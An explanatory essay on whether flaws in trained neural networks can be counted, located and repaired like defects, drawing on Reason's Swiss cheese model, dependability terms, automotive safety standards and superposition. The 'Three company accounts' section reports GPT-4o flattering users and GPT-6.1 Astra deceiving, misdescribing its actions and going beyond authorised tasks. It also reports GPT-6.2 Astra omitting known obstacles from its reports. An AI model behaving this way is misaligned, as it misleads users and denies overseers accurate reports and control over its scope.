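# Flaws in trained neural networks: whether they can be listed, located and tested for like defects

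## What are the holes in the Swiss cheese model of accidents?

The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen in systems with several layers of protection, such as hospitals, aircraft and nuclear power stations. Each slice of cheese stands for one layer, and the holes in it stand for that layer's weaknesses. A hazard does harm only when it passes through a hole in every slice. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the model between the late 1980s and 2000, and safety professionals in many industries now use it. On this model, inspectors can help prevent accidents by looking for holes and closing them before anyone gets hurt.

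Trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, don't fit that way of working well. A network's behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written instructions, so it can behave badly even when every part works as designed. The bad behaviour may appear only with a rare combination of inputs, once in many thousands of answers, or after someone invents a new way to phrase a request. How closely such flaws resemble the holes in the Swiss cheese model depends first on what a hole is, and safety researchers have never fully agreed on that.

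### Layers, holes and resident pathogens

The best-known version of the model is in Reason (2000), *Human error*, a short article for doctors. It starts with the many defences around any hazardous technology, which include engineered ones such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people, and the procedures people follow. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, uses the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. The slices, or defences, might include a convention for marking left and right on scans, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a second check of the records and the mark in the operating room. A mislabelled scan does no harm if one of the later checks catches it.

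Reason points out that, unlike the holes in real cheese, the holes in a defence keep opening, shutting and moving. An accident can happen only when holes in many layers momentarily line up.

He attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and their effect is usually brief. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, sometimes made many years before. These conditions can make mistakes more likely in the workplace, through time pressure, understaffing or fatigue. They can also create long-lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that people don't trust or procedures they can't follow.

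Reason called latent conditions the "resident pathogens" of a system before he developed the Swiss cheese model. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the comparison to a 1988 workshop paper and to the two years he spent as a medical student. Reason thought that industrial accidents, like cancer and heart disease, come from several factors together, each necessary but not enough on its own. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, blamed recent disasters on the "adverse conjunction of a large number of causal factors".

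The medical comparison came with several hypotheses. A system with more pathogens is more likely to have an accident. Complex systems have room for more pathogens, though a simple system with poor defences may still be more vulnerable than a complex one with good defences. People high in an organisation can create more pathogens than people at the bottom. The most important hypothesis for inspection is that people can detect pathogens in advance, whereas the particular slip that sets off an accident is hard to predict.

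John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, first drew the model's slices as a set of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub in 1987, following the nuclear industry's principle of defence in depth. Reason added the holes, and Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. By 2000 Reason was also comparing active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many people swat, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. He argued that draining the swamps is the better remedy.

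### The dispute over what a hole is

Thomas Perneger, a health researcher in Geneva, wanted to know whether professionals who use the picture see the same things in it. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, showed people Reason's diagram with the labels "hazards" and "losses" hidden, and asked them to tick every statement that matched their own reading. He recruited at a conference on health care quality in Amsterdam and through websites, and collected 159 usable questionnaires. He analysed the 85 from people who called themselves very or quite familiar with the model. Their answers to the question of what a hole represents were these:

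| Statement about a hole | Share who ticked it | Perneger's scoring |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness in defences against error | 63.5% | fits the model |
| An opportunity for error | 62.4% | fits the model |
| A latent error | 32.9% | fits the model |
| An unsafe act | 20.0% | fits the model |
| A loss due to an error | 5.9% | does not fit |

Respondents averaged 15.3 correct answers out of 23 on the whole questionnaire, against 11.5 for guessing. That average overstates how well they did, because leaving a wrong statement unticked counted as a correct answer. Twelve of the statements were wrong, so a blank form would have scored 12. The average respondent ticked 5.3 of the 11 statements that did fit the model.

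The sample was small and self-selected, and Perneger wrote the questionnaire himself without testing its reliability. He also decided which answers fitted the model, which matters for the question about holes because he counts a latent error or an unsafe act as a hole, whereas Reason's article describes them as reasons why holes arise. A careful reader of Reason could therefore have left both boxes empty. Perneger notes that unsafe acts had their own slice in the 1990 version of the diagram. Some of the disagreement he measured therefore comes from the model rather than the respondents.

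When asked how to make health care safer, 89.4% of the professionals surveyed ticked plugging a hole and 31.8% ticked adding a slice. Most of them therefore saw a hole as something to plug, however they defined it.

Other critics object to the picture as a theory of accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineering safety researcher, called it a new version of the 1930s domino model, in which each falling tile knocks over the next. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, classed it as "complex linear", a step short of models in which causes and effects act on each other. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that the comparison with dominoes confuses two kinds of cause. The fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the rest, whereas a hole is only necessary for the accident, since the next barrier will normally hold if one fails. Investigators therefore look for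 the failures without which the accident would not have happened. That seems right as a reading of Reason, although *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* still groups the model with the dominoes as a "chain-of-event" model. In Hopkins's account, major accidents usually happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were missing altogether, rather than because small gaps happened to line up.

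Critics also complain that the diagram gives users no rule for matching slices and holes to things in a real hospital or cockpit. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues have tried to supply one by describing barriers that break down at four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision, and the influence of the organisation. But an investigator who looks for latent conditions can nearly always find some. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, criticised the "tenacious and dogmatic search" for them in cases where the main cause might have been a plain human mistake. Reason himself had written in 1997 that the search for such conditions might have gone too far.

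He conceded more in 2006, in *Revisiting the "Swiss Cheese" Model of Accidents*, a paper he wrote with Hollnagel and Paries for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, they granted that no standard scientific method could refute the model and no crucial experiment could decide against it, but added that nobody had intended it as a scientific model of that sort.

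Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model because managers, engineers, nurses and regulators can all use the same drawing, and they accept some looseness in return. They also argue that the model deserves the name "systemic", since it includes senior decision-makers, and that critics have attacked the simplified drawing of 2000 while ignoring Reason's richer versions. They suspect commercial motives as well, since accident models help to sell consultancy, but even if they are right, this has no bearing on whether the objections are sound. Their main defence is reasonable for a drawing that people use to start a conversation. A loose drawing is much less help to an inspector who has to certify that no holes remain, because two inspectors with different ideas of a hole will produce different lists.

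Bracco and Ivaldi (2023) argue in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* that a metaphor draws attention to some features of a thing and away from others. Anyone can count the holes in a slice of cheese and see where each one is and where it ends. Many of Reason's latent conditions cannot be counted or located in this way. It is hard to say how many latent conditions an understaffed ward contains, or where in the hospital they are, and hiring more nurses also changes the budget, the rota and the training. A latent condition can also exist without anyone having broken a rule, since Reason held that the decisions behind latent conditions "may be mistaken, but they need not be". For this reason, and on Wreathall's advice, he stopped calling them latent "errors". He thought a limited set of indicators could show the state of an organisation,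 much as heart rate and blood pressure show a doctor the state of a patient, and he did not ask for a complete list of latent conditions.

The holes Reason described in organisations were often messy, so it would be unfair to him to call them neat and only the flaws in neural networks messy. Those flaws differ more sharply from the weaknesses assumed in the inspection practice that people draw from his model, in which someone finds a weakness, records it, repairs it and crosses it off.

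### Fault, error and failure

Computing has a stricter vocabulary for these ideas. A standard source, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), separates three words that ordinary speech mixes up. A *failure* occurs when the user gets something other than the service the system should provide. An *error* is a wrong state inside the system, which may or may not lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of the error. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes the three as a chain. A fault leads to an error when it is activated, the error leads to a failure when it propagates, and the failure of one system can cause a fault in another.

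Suppose a parcel company charges a heavy rate for parcels of 10 kg or more, and a programmer writes `weight > 10` where the tariff requires `weight >= 10`. The missing character is the fault. For months, the program charges the right price for parcels of 9 kg and 11 kg. Then somebody posts a parcel of exactly 10 kg. The program stores the parcel in memory as light, which is the error, and prints an invoice at the light rate, which is the failure. If the customer had been on a flat-rate contract, the program would have stored the same wrong value but still printed the right price, so there would have been an error but no failure. If the invoice goes on to the company's accounts, the wrong price becomes a fault there.

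The missing character resembles one of Reason's latent conditions in that it lies dormant until it combines with something else. But it is on a specific line of code, and a programmer who finds that line can correct it in a second.

### What training produces

A neural network is also a program, but most of what determines its behaviour is a very large collection of numbers, its *weights*. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph or text converted to numbers, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a fixed function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer gives the output. The network thus computes *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the input, *w* is all the weights, and *y* is the output. Engineers write *f*, which is usually short, but nobody writes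 *w*, which contains billions of numbers in a large language model.

Training sets the weights. It typically begins with random values. A training program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a *loss*, *L*(*w*), a number that grows as the outputs depart from the wanted ones. It then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step that way:

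*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

Here ∇*L*(*w*) is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and η is the step size. The program repeats this update many times. If training goes well, the network does well on the examples and also on similar inputs that were not used in training.

No one writes rules for particular cases, so a network that recognises road signs has no line of code for a stop sign under snow. The same weights, acting together, determine how it reads snowy signs, clean signs and signs at night. It may misread the snowy sign even though the code and the hardware are both working correctly. Engineers call this an *insufficiency*, a limit in what the network has learned, rather than a malfunction.

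Language models, the networks behind chatbots, add chance to this. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or a piece of a word. The surrounding software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *a*, made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, to a question *q* is the product of the steps:

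*P*(*a* | *q*) = *P*(*a*₁ | *q*) × *P*(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × *P*(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

Training therefore produces a probability distribution over answers, and a person who asks the question once sees a single draw from it. The usual final step of the calculation gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, every possible answer has some chance of appearing, including every harmful one. Further training can make a bad answer extremely rare without eliminating it. By contrast, the parcel program wrongly charges the standard tariff for every 10 kg parcel until someone corrects the line, and for none afterwards.

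### Four tests of a discrete defect

The parcel fault is the kind of weakness for which the routine of finding, recording and repairing works well. Four properties make it so, and together they can serve as tests of whether a flaw is a *discrete defect*:

1. **Inspectors can count it.** They agree on where one flaw ends and the next begins, so that "seven found, two still open" means something.
2. **Inspectors can locate it.** It is in a particular line, part or place, and they can point to it.
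3. **Engineers can remove it on its own.** The repair leaves the rest of the system's behaviour as it was, so earlier test results still hold.
4. **Inspectors can show that it departs from a specification.** Some prior statement of what the system should do settles that this is a flaw, whatever anyone feels about the result.

These are working criteria for this reference, not a definition from Reason or the dependability literature. The missing character in the parcel program meets all four because it is one fault, it is in one line, correcting it changes only the price of 10 kg parcels, and the tariff gives the correct price. Understaffing on a ward does badly on the first three criteria and meets the fourth only if someone has set a minimum number of nurses.

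A flaw can also pass some of the tests and fail others. A garage may cure a rattle by replacing half the engine without learning where it came from, and a mechanic may trace a rattle to a loose panel even though no specification forbids the rattle. The tests also don't measure danger. A flaw that fails all four can be as deadly as one that passes, but nobody can check it off a list of defects.

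## Does a network that fails contain a fault?

A single wrong invoice proves that the parcel program contains a fault, because the tariff fixes the right price for every parcel. Neural networks rarely have anything like a tariff. Engineers train them mainly for jobs whose rules nobody can write down, such as telling a pedestrian from a lamp post in a photograph, and expect them to get some inputs wrong. It is therefore unclear what one wrong output proves. Researchers who build tools for testing and repairing networks disagree about whether to call the cause of a wrong output a fault, and some are inconsistent within a single paper.

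### Faults that nobody committed

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, present Arachne, a tool that corrects an image classifier's mistakes by changing some of its weights. They use the vocabulary of ordinary debugging but question whether it fits. People introduce faults into code by typing the wrong thing, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training, and its makers expect some of it. They call it a philosophical question whether such a network contains a fault, leave the question open, and use the word for convenience.

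Researchers who test repair tools for ordinary software can use collections of known faults, each with its faulty line and the correction. Nobody can compile such a collection for neural networks, because nobody wrote the causes of their misbehaviour. Sohn and colleagues therefore made their own failing networks. They stopped training some early, so that accuracy stayed below 90%, reasoning that poor training is the counterpart of poor coding. They trained others fully and collected the mistakes that remained. The comparison with poor coding works less well for the fully trained networks, which made mistakes even though nobody had trained them badly.

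Arachne needs a specification of correct behaviour to work towards, and its makers supply one as a set of correctly labelled images. A wrong answer on one of those images does depart from the specification. But the specification covers only those images. It doesn't fix the right answer for a new photograph, whereas the tariff also covers future parcels.

One could settle the matter by definition. In the dependability vocabulary, a fault is whatever causes an error, and no person need have put it there, so a network that goes wrong contains a fault automatically. That usage is consistent, but an inspector gains very little from it. She still doesn't know how many faults there are, what they consist of, or whether the network's makers ever promised anything different. (Some testers do arrive at a number by clustering similar wrong predictions, though what they count is groups of symptoms.)

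Researchers who try to trace failures to their causes are usually more cautious. In *DeepLocalize*, Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021) call a wrong classification a "failure case" and say that it does not necessarily show a bug, because no network can guarantee 100% correct answers. This is right about single errors. If a classifier's developers promised that it would label 95% of pictures correctly, it may mislabel one and still meet that standard.

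An error may still come from a bug, even if it doesn't prove there is one. Wardat and colleagues collected 40 faulty neural network programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. In one, a developer could not understand why his network's accuracy was so low. He had chosen the wrong loss function for a classification task and had left out the activation function, which each unit should apply to its sum, in two of the layers. Both were coding mistakes that another programmer could correct. However, nobody could tell this network from one with poor training data by looking only at the wrong classifications.

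DeepLocalize, the tool the paper is named after, monitors the values inside a network during training. It detected a fault in 34 of the 40 programs but located it in only 21, even though each fault was a person's mistake in a few lines of code. The best of the checks built into Keras, a popular software library for building networks, detected 32 and located none.

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, also say that a misclassification need not mean a bug. They list eight symptoms that point to a definite cause. Seven are signs of trouble in training, such as weights that never change because the step size is too small, and the eighth is a Trojan, a misbehaviour that someone has planted in the network. But they then label neurons "faulty" by comparing the runs in which a network answers correctly with the runs in which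 it doesn't. If a wrong answer need not come from a bug, a neuron that is active during wrong answers need not be faulty, since it might just respond to difficult pictures.

### Errors that excuse their makers

Calling errors inevitable also suits the people who would otherwise have to answer for them. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, made this complaint about ordinary software in 1996. She wrote that developers spoke of bugs as natural hazards of any large system, and so as a "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends the complaint to machine learning.

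They grant that calling errors unavoidable has become a more believable excuse. Misclassification and chance are part of how these systems work, and many experts would call them features rather than bugs. Even the best-trained models make some errors. Engineers are suspicious of a model that scores 100%, since it has probably fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones. But careless developers can say that some errors are unavoidable just as easily as careful ones.

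Cooper and colleagues imagine a network that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it achieves that accuracy, its developers can say they expected every misdiagnosis. If it performs much worse, they can blame a "bug", when the real cause may be negligence or a difference between the patients in the training data and those in the clinic. At 94% accuracy, the network would misdiagnose 600 of 10,000 patients. If it misdiagnosed 1,200, the extra 600 would need an explanation, but no patient could show that her misdiagnosis was one of the extra ones.

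Some errors come from the idea behind the task. Developers have trained networks to identify criminals from their physical features. Such a network may match its labels better than chance and meet every target its developers set, even though the premise that criminals have a recognisable look is false. Checking the network against its specification would not reveal this error, because the specification assumes the same premise.

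These arguments are persuasive about responsibility, but they do less to settle whether the network contains a fault, because people can be at fault for how they use a network that works as described. A hospital would be at fault, for example, if it let the 94% classifier decide alone who sees a doctor. Cooper and colleagues also observe that which errors are inevitable changes over time, since an error that nobody could have prevented becomes negligence once a tool exists to catch it. A developer who claims that errors were inevitable should at least have said beforehand how many to expect and of what kind.

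### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Car makers have had to work with numbers of that sort. Their older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a failed memory chip or a programming mistake in the braking software. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers danger from insufficiencies and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It requires manufacturers to set a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal.

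The standard divides driving scenarios according to whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers have examined the scenario and the system copes | Engineers know that the system can cause harm here |
| Unknown | The system would cope, but nobody has checked | The system could cause harm, and nobody knows it yet |

Engineers test and drive the car to find unknown unsafe scenarios. They then improve the system or forbid its use in those conditions. They have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small, but they don't have to show that no unknown unsafe scenario remains, which would be impossible.

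This scheme lists situations on the road, whereas a list of defects would list parts of the car. An engineer can write down "low sun behind a pedestrian" without knowing which weights are involved. A single limit in what the network has learned may account for dozens of entries, so nobody can infer the number of flaws from the length of the list.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, rebuilds the chain of fault, error and failure around the same ideas. In the example of the stop sign under snow, training data with too few snowy signs leaves the network with an insufficiency. This does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, an input that exposes the insufficiency, such as a stop sign half covered in snow. The network then produces an erroneous output, "no sign". Other software between the network and the brakes may still compensate for the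 error. It may suppress the network's answer when an input looks unlike the training data, repeat the calculation by another method, or check whether the answer is plausible. Burton counts the result as a safety-related failure only if these measures don't compensate for the error and the car takes an unsafe action, such as driving into the junction without stopping.

Burton's insufficiency takes the place of the fault in the older chain, and the new term changes what engineers look for. An engineer looking for a fault tries to find the point where the system departs from its design, and the snow case has no such point. Burton leaves faults in the code and hardware to the older standards. For insufficiencies, engineers would instead examine the training data, the network's architecture, the software that checks its outputs, and the measured error rate.

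### A promise about every input, or about most of them

An error rate is only useful if someone has defined what counts as an error. Except in the most trivial tasks, engineers can't write down the correct output for every possible input, so Burton asks them to state conditions the outputs must meet. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague. The engineers must specify what counts as a pedestrian, how distant and how obscured a pedestrian the network should still detect, and how many times in a row it can miss one before the car does something dangerous.

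The result is a kind of contract. Let *i* be an input from the set *I* of all possible inputs, and *M*(*i*) the system's output for it. *A*(*i*) means that the input meets the assumptions about where and how people will use the system. *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) means that the output meets the guarantees. The strict form of the contract is:

for every *i* in *I*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Whenever an input meets the assumptions, the output must meet the guarantees, and one counterexample is enough to break the contract. Burton accepts that nobody can prove this for a realistic system and puts a probability in its place:

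Σ *P*(*i*) over inputs that meet *A* and *G* ÷ Σ *P*(*i*) over inputs that meet *A* ≥ *AC*

*P*(*i*) is the probability of meeting input *i* in the operating domain. The left-hand side is the probability that the output meets the guarantees, given that the input meets the assumptions. *AC*, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest probability the engineers will tolerate.

Suppose that a pedestrian detector has to work in daylight and at dusk but not in thick fog, and must report any pedestrian within 40 metres. To keep the sums short, suppose also that only four kinds of scene ever occur:

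| Pedestrian within 40 metres | Probability | Meets *A* | Meets *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking in daylight | 0.6000 | yes | yes |
| Walking at dusk | 0.1992 | yes | yes |
| Pushing a bicycle at dusk | 0.0008 | yes | no |
| Walking in thick fog | 0.2000 | no | no |

The detector fails the strict contract because it misses everyone who pushes a bicycle at dusk, a case that meets the assumptions but breaks the guarantee. Its misses in fog don't count against it, because the assumptions exclude fog. Under the probabilistic contract, it scores 0.7992 ÷ 0.8000 = 0.999. It passes if the manufacturer has set *AC* at 0.998 and fails if the manufacturer has set it at 0.9995, although it misses the same people either way.

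The answer to the question Sohn and colleagues left open therefore depends on the contract. If the contract is strict, one missed pedestrian proves that the network departs from its specification. A probabilistic contract specifies a rate, so one miss proves nothing, and the network can violate the contract without any particular error being responsible, as with the 1,200 misdiagnoses.

A rate also gives little information about who bears the errors. Burton therefore allows for other kinds of guarantee, such as a limit on successive errors or an even spread of errors across classes of input. A guarantee can also require the network's confidence to match its record, so that about 80% of the objects it reports with a confidence of 0.8 are really there. The miss at dusk would be a departure again if the manufacturer added a guarantee for people with bicycles, but it could do that only if it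 had thought of bicycles first.

Changing the assumptions can also change the verdict. If the manufacturer removes dusk from the operating domain, the bicycle scene no longer counts and the detector meets even the strict contract, with its weights unchanged. Burton expects that for many applications engineers will have to narrow the scope in some such way before they can make a convincing case. Excluding dusk makes the car safer if the car actually stays off the road then, but Burton's paper sets aside how to establish that the assumptions hold in use.

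In practice nobody knows *P*(*i*) for something as varied as driving, so Burton uses a measured failure rate, λ, which is the number of tested inputs that meet *A* and violate *G*, divided by the number that meet *A*. The system passes if 1 − λ > *AC*. Since this formula gives every tested input the same weight, λ depends heavily on which inputs are tested. Among 1,000 scenes that meet *A*, drawn in their natural proportions, about one would show a bicycle at dusk, where the detector fails, so λ would be about 0.001. The same detector gets a λ of 0.1 if a tester who suspects trouble with bicycles makes 100 of the 1,000 scenes show one at dusk, and 0 if the tester has never thought of bicycles and includes none.

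### When the test set leaves the choice open

Many developers have no contract of this kind. They hold back part of their data as a test set and accept a network that scores well on it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that networks can score equally well on such a test set and still behave differently on data from other sources. They called a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many such networks. They trained sets of networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. In one experiment, networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina scored much alike on the ordinary test set but differed noticeably on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

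This can happen in a toy network with two weights that computes *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is 1 if a road sign has eight sides and *x*₂ is 1 if it is red. Every sign in the data is either a red octagon, for which the right output is 1, or neither red nor octagonal, for which it is 0. The network gets all of these right whenever its weights add up to 1. Because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal in the data, training changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays what it was at the random start. Training from (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2), and training from (0, 0.6) ends at (0.2, 0.8).

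The next input to both networks is a stop sign whose red paint has faded, so *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. The network with weights (0.8, 0.2) outputs 0.8, and the other outputs 0.2. With a cut-off at 0.5, only the first network detects the sign.

The network that misses the faded sign meets every requirement its developers wrote down. One could argue that it violates an unwritten requirement, because everybody knows a faded stop sign is still a stop sign, and the driver would surely agree. But no inspector could have checked the network against that requirement before somebody thought of faded paint, and by then the developers could have added faded signs to the training data.

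Underspecification also weakens the argument that a particular error was unavoidable. Black, Raghavan and Barocas argued in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that where many models are equally accurate, developers can choose among them for other qualities, such as fairness, without losing accuracy. If another seed would have produced an equally accurate network that reads faded signs, then the failure to read them was avoidable, even if some number of errors was not. The experiments of 2020 used networks far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, so they can't show how large such differences are now, though the toy case doesn't depend on size.

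### Three company accounts

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained that its answers had become worse, while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the software and servers around the model, although from outside it had looked like the normal variation in a trained network's answers.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August in how the company spread its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A separate misconfiguration on 25 August gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

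The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. To pick each next token, the software around Claude ranks the candidates by probability and samples from the most likely ones. The bug sometimes made a shortcut for this ranking return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. In December 2024, the engineers had installed a workaround for another problem, in which the most likely token occasionally disappeared, and the workaround happened to hide the compiler bug too. In August 2025, they believed they had fixed the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools.

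Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. After finding the causes, the engineers corrected the routing, rolled back the other two changes and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. In a similar episode the following spring, users complained about the company's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three unrelated product changes, which reached different users at different times and did not alter the model's weights.

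On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter its users and agree with them far too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the problem in two posts that spring, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The problem came from training, in which OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new reward signal that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining flattery.

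The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update. Its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy.

OpenAI found the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks, before its planned public release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

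The same model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said that it is still difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while having it push through obstacles. If so, the unwanted behaviour may be partly an excess of something OpenAI wanted. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company would look for the root cause, keep the same base model and train it further with rewards for the right behaviour. OpenAI could therefore choose a remedy before finding the cause, which a programmer usually can't do with a faulty line of code.

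OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI considered the new model fit for release although it still had a weakness in honest reporting. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether the new model improves on the one that OpenAI shelved.

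The four tests of a discrete defect separate these cases fairly clearly:

| | Anthropic's 2025 bugs | GPT-4o's flattery | GPT-6.1 Astra's overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, three | No agreed way to count | No agreed way to count |
| Can they locate it? | Yes, in routing, a server setting and a compiler | In a set of training changes, with no known place in the weights | Not when OpenAI shelved the model |
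| Can engineers remove it on its own? | Yes, with one complication | OpenAI withdrew the whole update | OpenAI withheld the whole model |
| Does it depart from a specification? | Yes | Yes, from a rule in words with no threshold | Yes, from a standard of degree |

The word defect fits Anthropic's three bugs, but even discrete defects can depend on one another. The engineers exposed the compiler bug by removing a workaround for a different problem. They also had some trouble with the specification, because behaviour they had taken for a bug in December 2024 was what the compiler was expected to do under a default setting.

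GPT-4o's flattery passes only the test of specification. OpenAI removed the flattery by going back to the earlier version, but this also removed whatever the update had improved. One can reasonably speak of a defect in how OpenAI trained and tested the model, because somebody chose the new reward signal and developers can weigh such a signal differently next time. It is much harder to speak of a defect in the model itself.

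The word "fault" fits GPT-6.1 Astra least well. Jain described the model as not quite meeting the bar, and, as with Burton's acceptance criterion, that judgment depends on a threshold people set. The same weights would have passed if the bar had been slightly lower.

An engineer can't, however, tell an insufficiency from a defect by the outputs alone, and has to trace the cause before classifying the failure. Claude's bad answers in 2025 were rare and erratic, as people tend to imagine the flaws of a learned system, but they came from ordinary bugs. GPT-4o's flattery was common enough for the public to notice within days, yet it didn't come from a bug in the code.

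## Can a flaw be located in a network and removed on its own?

Anthropic's engineers could identify the bugs behind Claude's bad answers, but nobody could locate the part of GPT-4o that made it flatter people. The tools for looking inside networks may still be poor, and if so, many insufficiencies will turn out to be ordinary defects once the tools improve. Or networks may store what they learn in a way that gives most flaws no separate location. There is evidence for both explanations, and the answer depends largely on the kind of flaw.

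### One neuron, several features

Checking a network's simple units, called *neurons*, one at a time may not locate a flaw, because each neuron may not stand for a single property of the input, such as snow or a stop sign. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can store more of these properties, or *features*, than it has neurons. The numbers that a layer's neurons produce for a given input are its *activations*. The network gives each feature a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activations, and lets the directions overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*.

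Suppose that a network has to pass three facts about a road scene through a layer of two neurons: whether there is a stop sign, whether it is snowing, and whether it is dusk. It can give each feature its own pair of activations:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dusk | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When several features are present, their contributions add up. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. A stop sign on a clear day produces activations of 1 and 0, so the reading for the stop sign is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The totals for snow and dusk are both −0.5 and are replaced with zero, so all three readings are correct.

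Errors arise when features occur together. A stop sign in snow produces activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the reading for the sign falls to 0.5. If the car stops only at a reading of 0.6 or more, it drives past the sign. When the sign appears in snow at dusk, the contributions of the three features cancel out, and both activations are zero, just as they would be for an empty scene.

No single neuron is to blame for this. Neuron 1 takes part in all three features, and snow takes up both neurons. The flaw lies in the angles between the directions. An engineer could change one of those angles by giving snow the pair (0, 1), at right angles to the stop sign:

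| Scene | Readings before (sign, snow, dusk) | Readings after (sign, snow, dusk) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Stop sign in snow | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Snow at dusk | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.13, 0.13 |

The network now classifies the stop sign in snow correctly, but it barely registers snow at dusk, which it used to register at half strength. A third neuron would solve the problem by giving each feature its own neuron. But if the superposition hypothesis is right, large networks have far more features than neurons.

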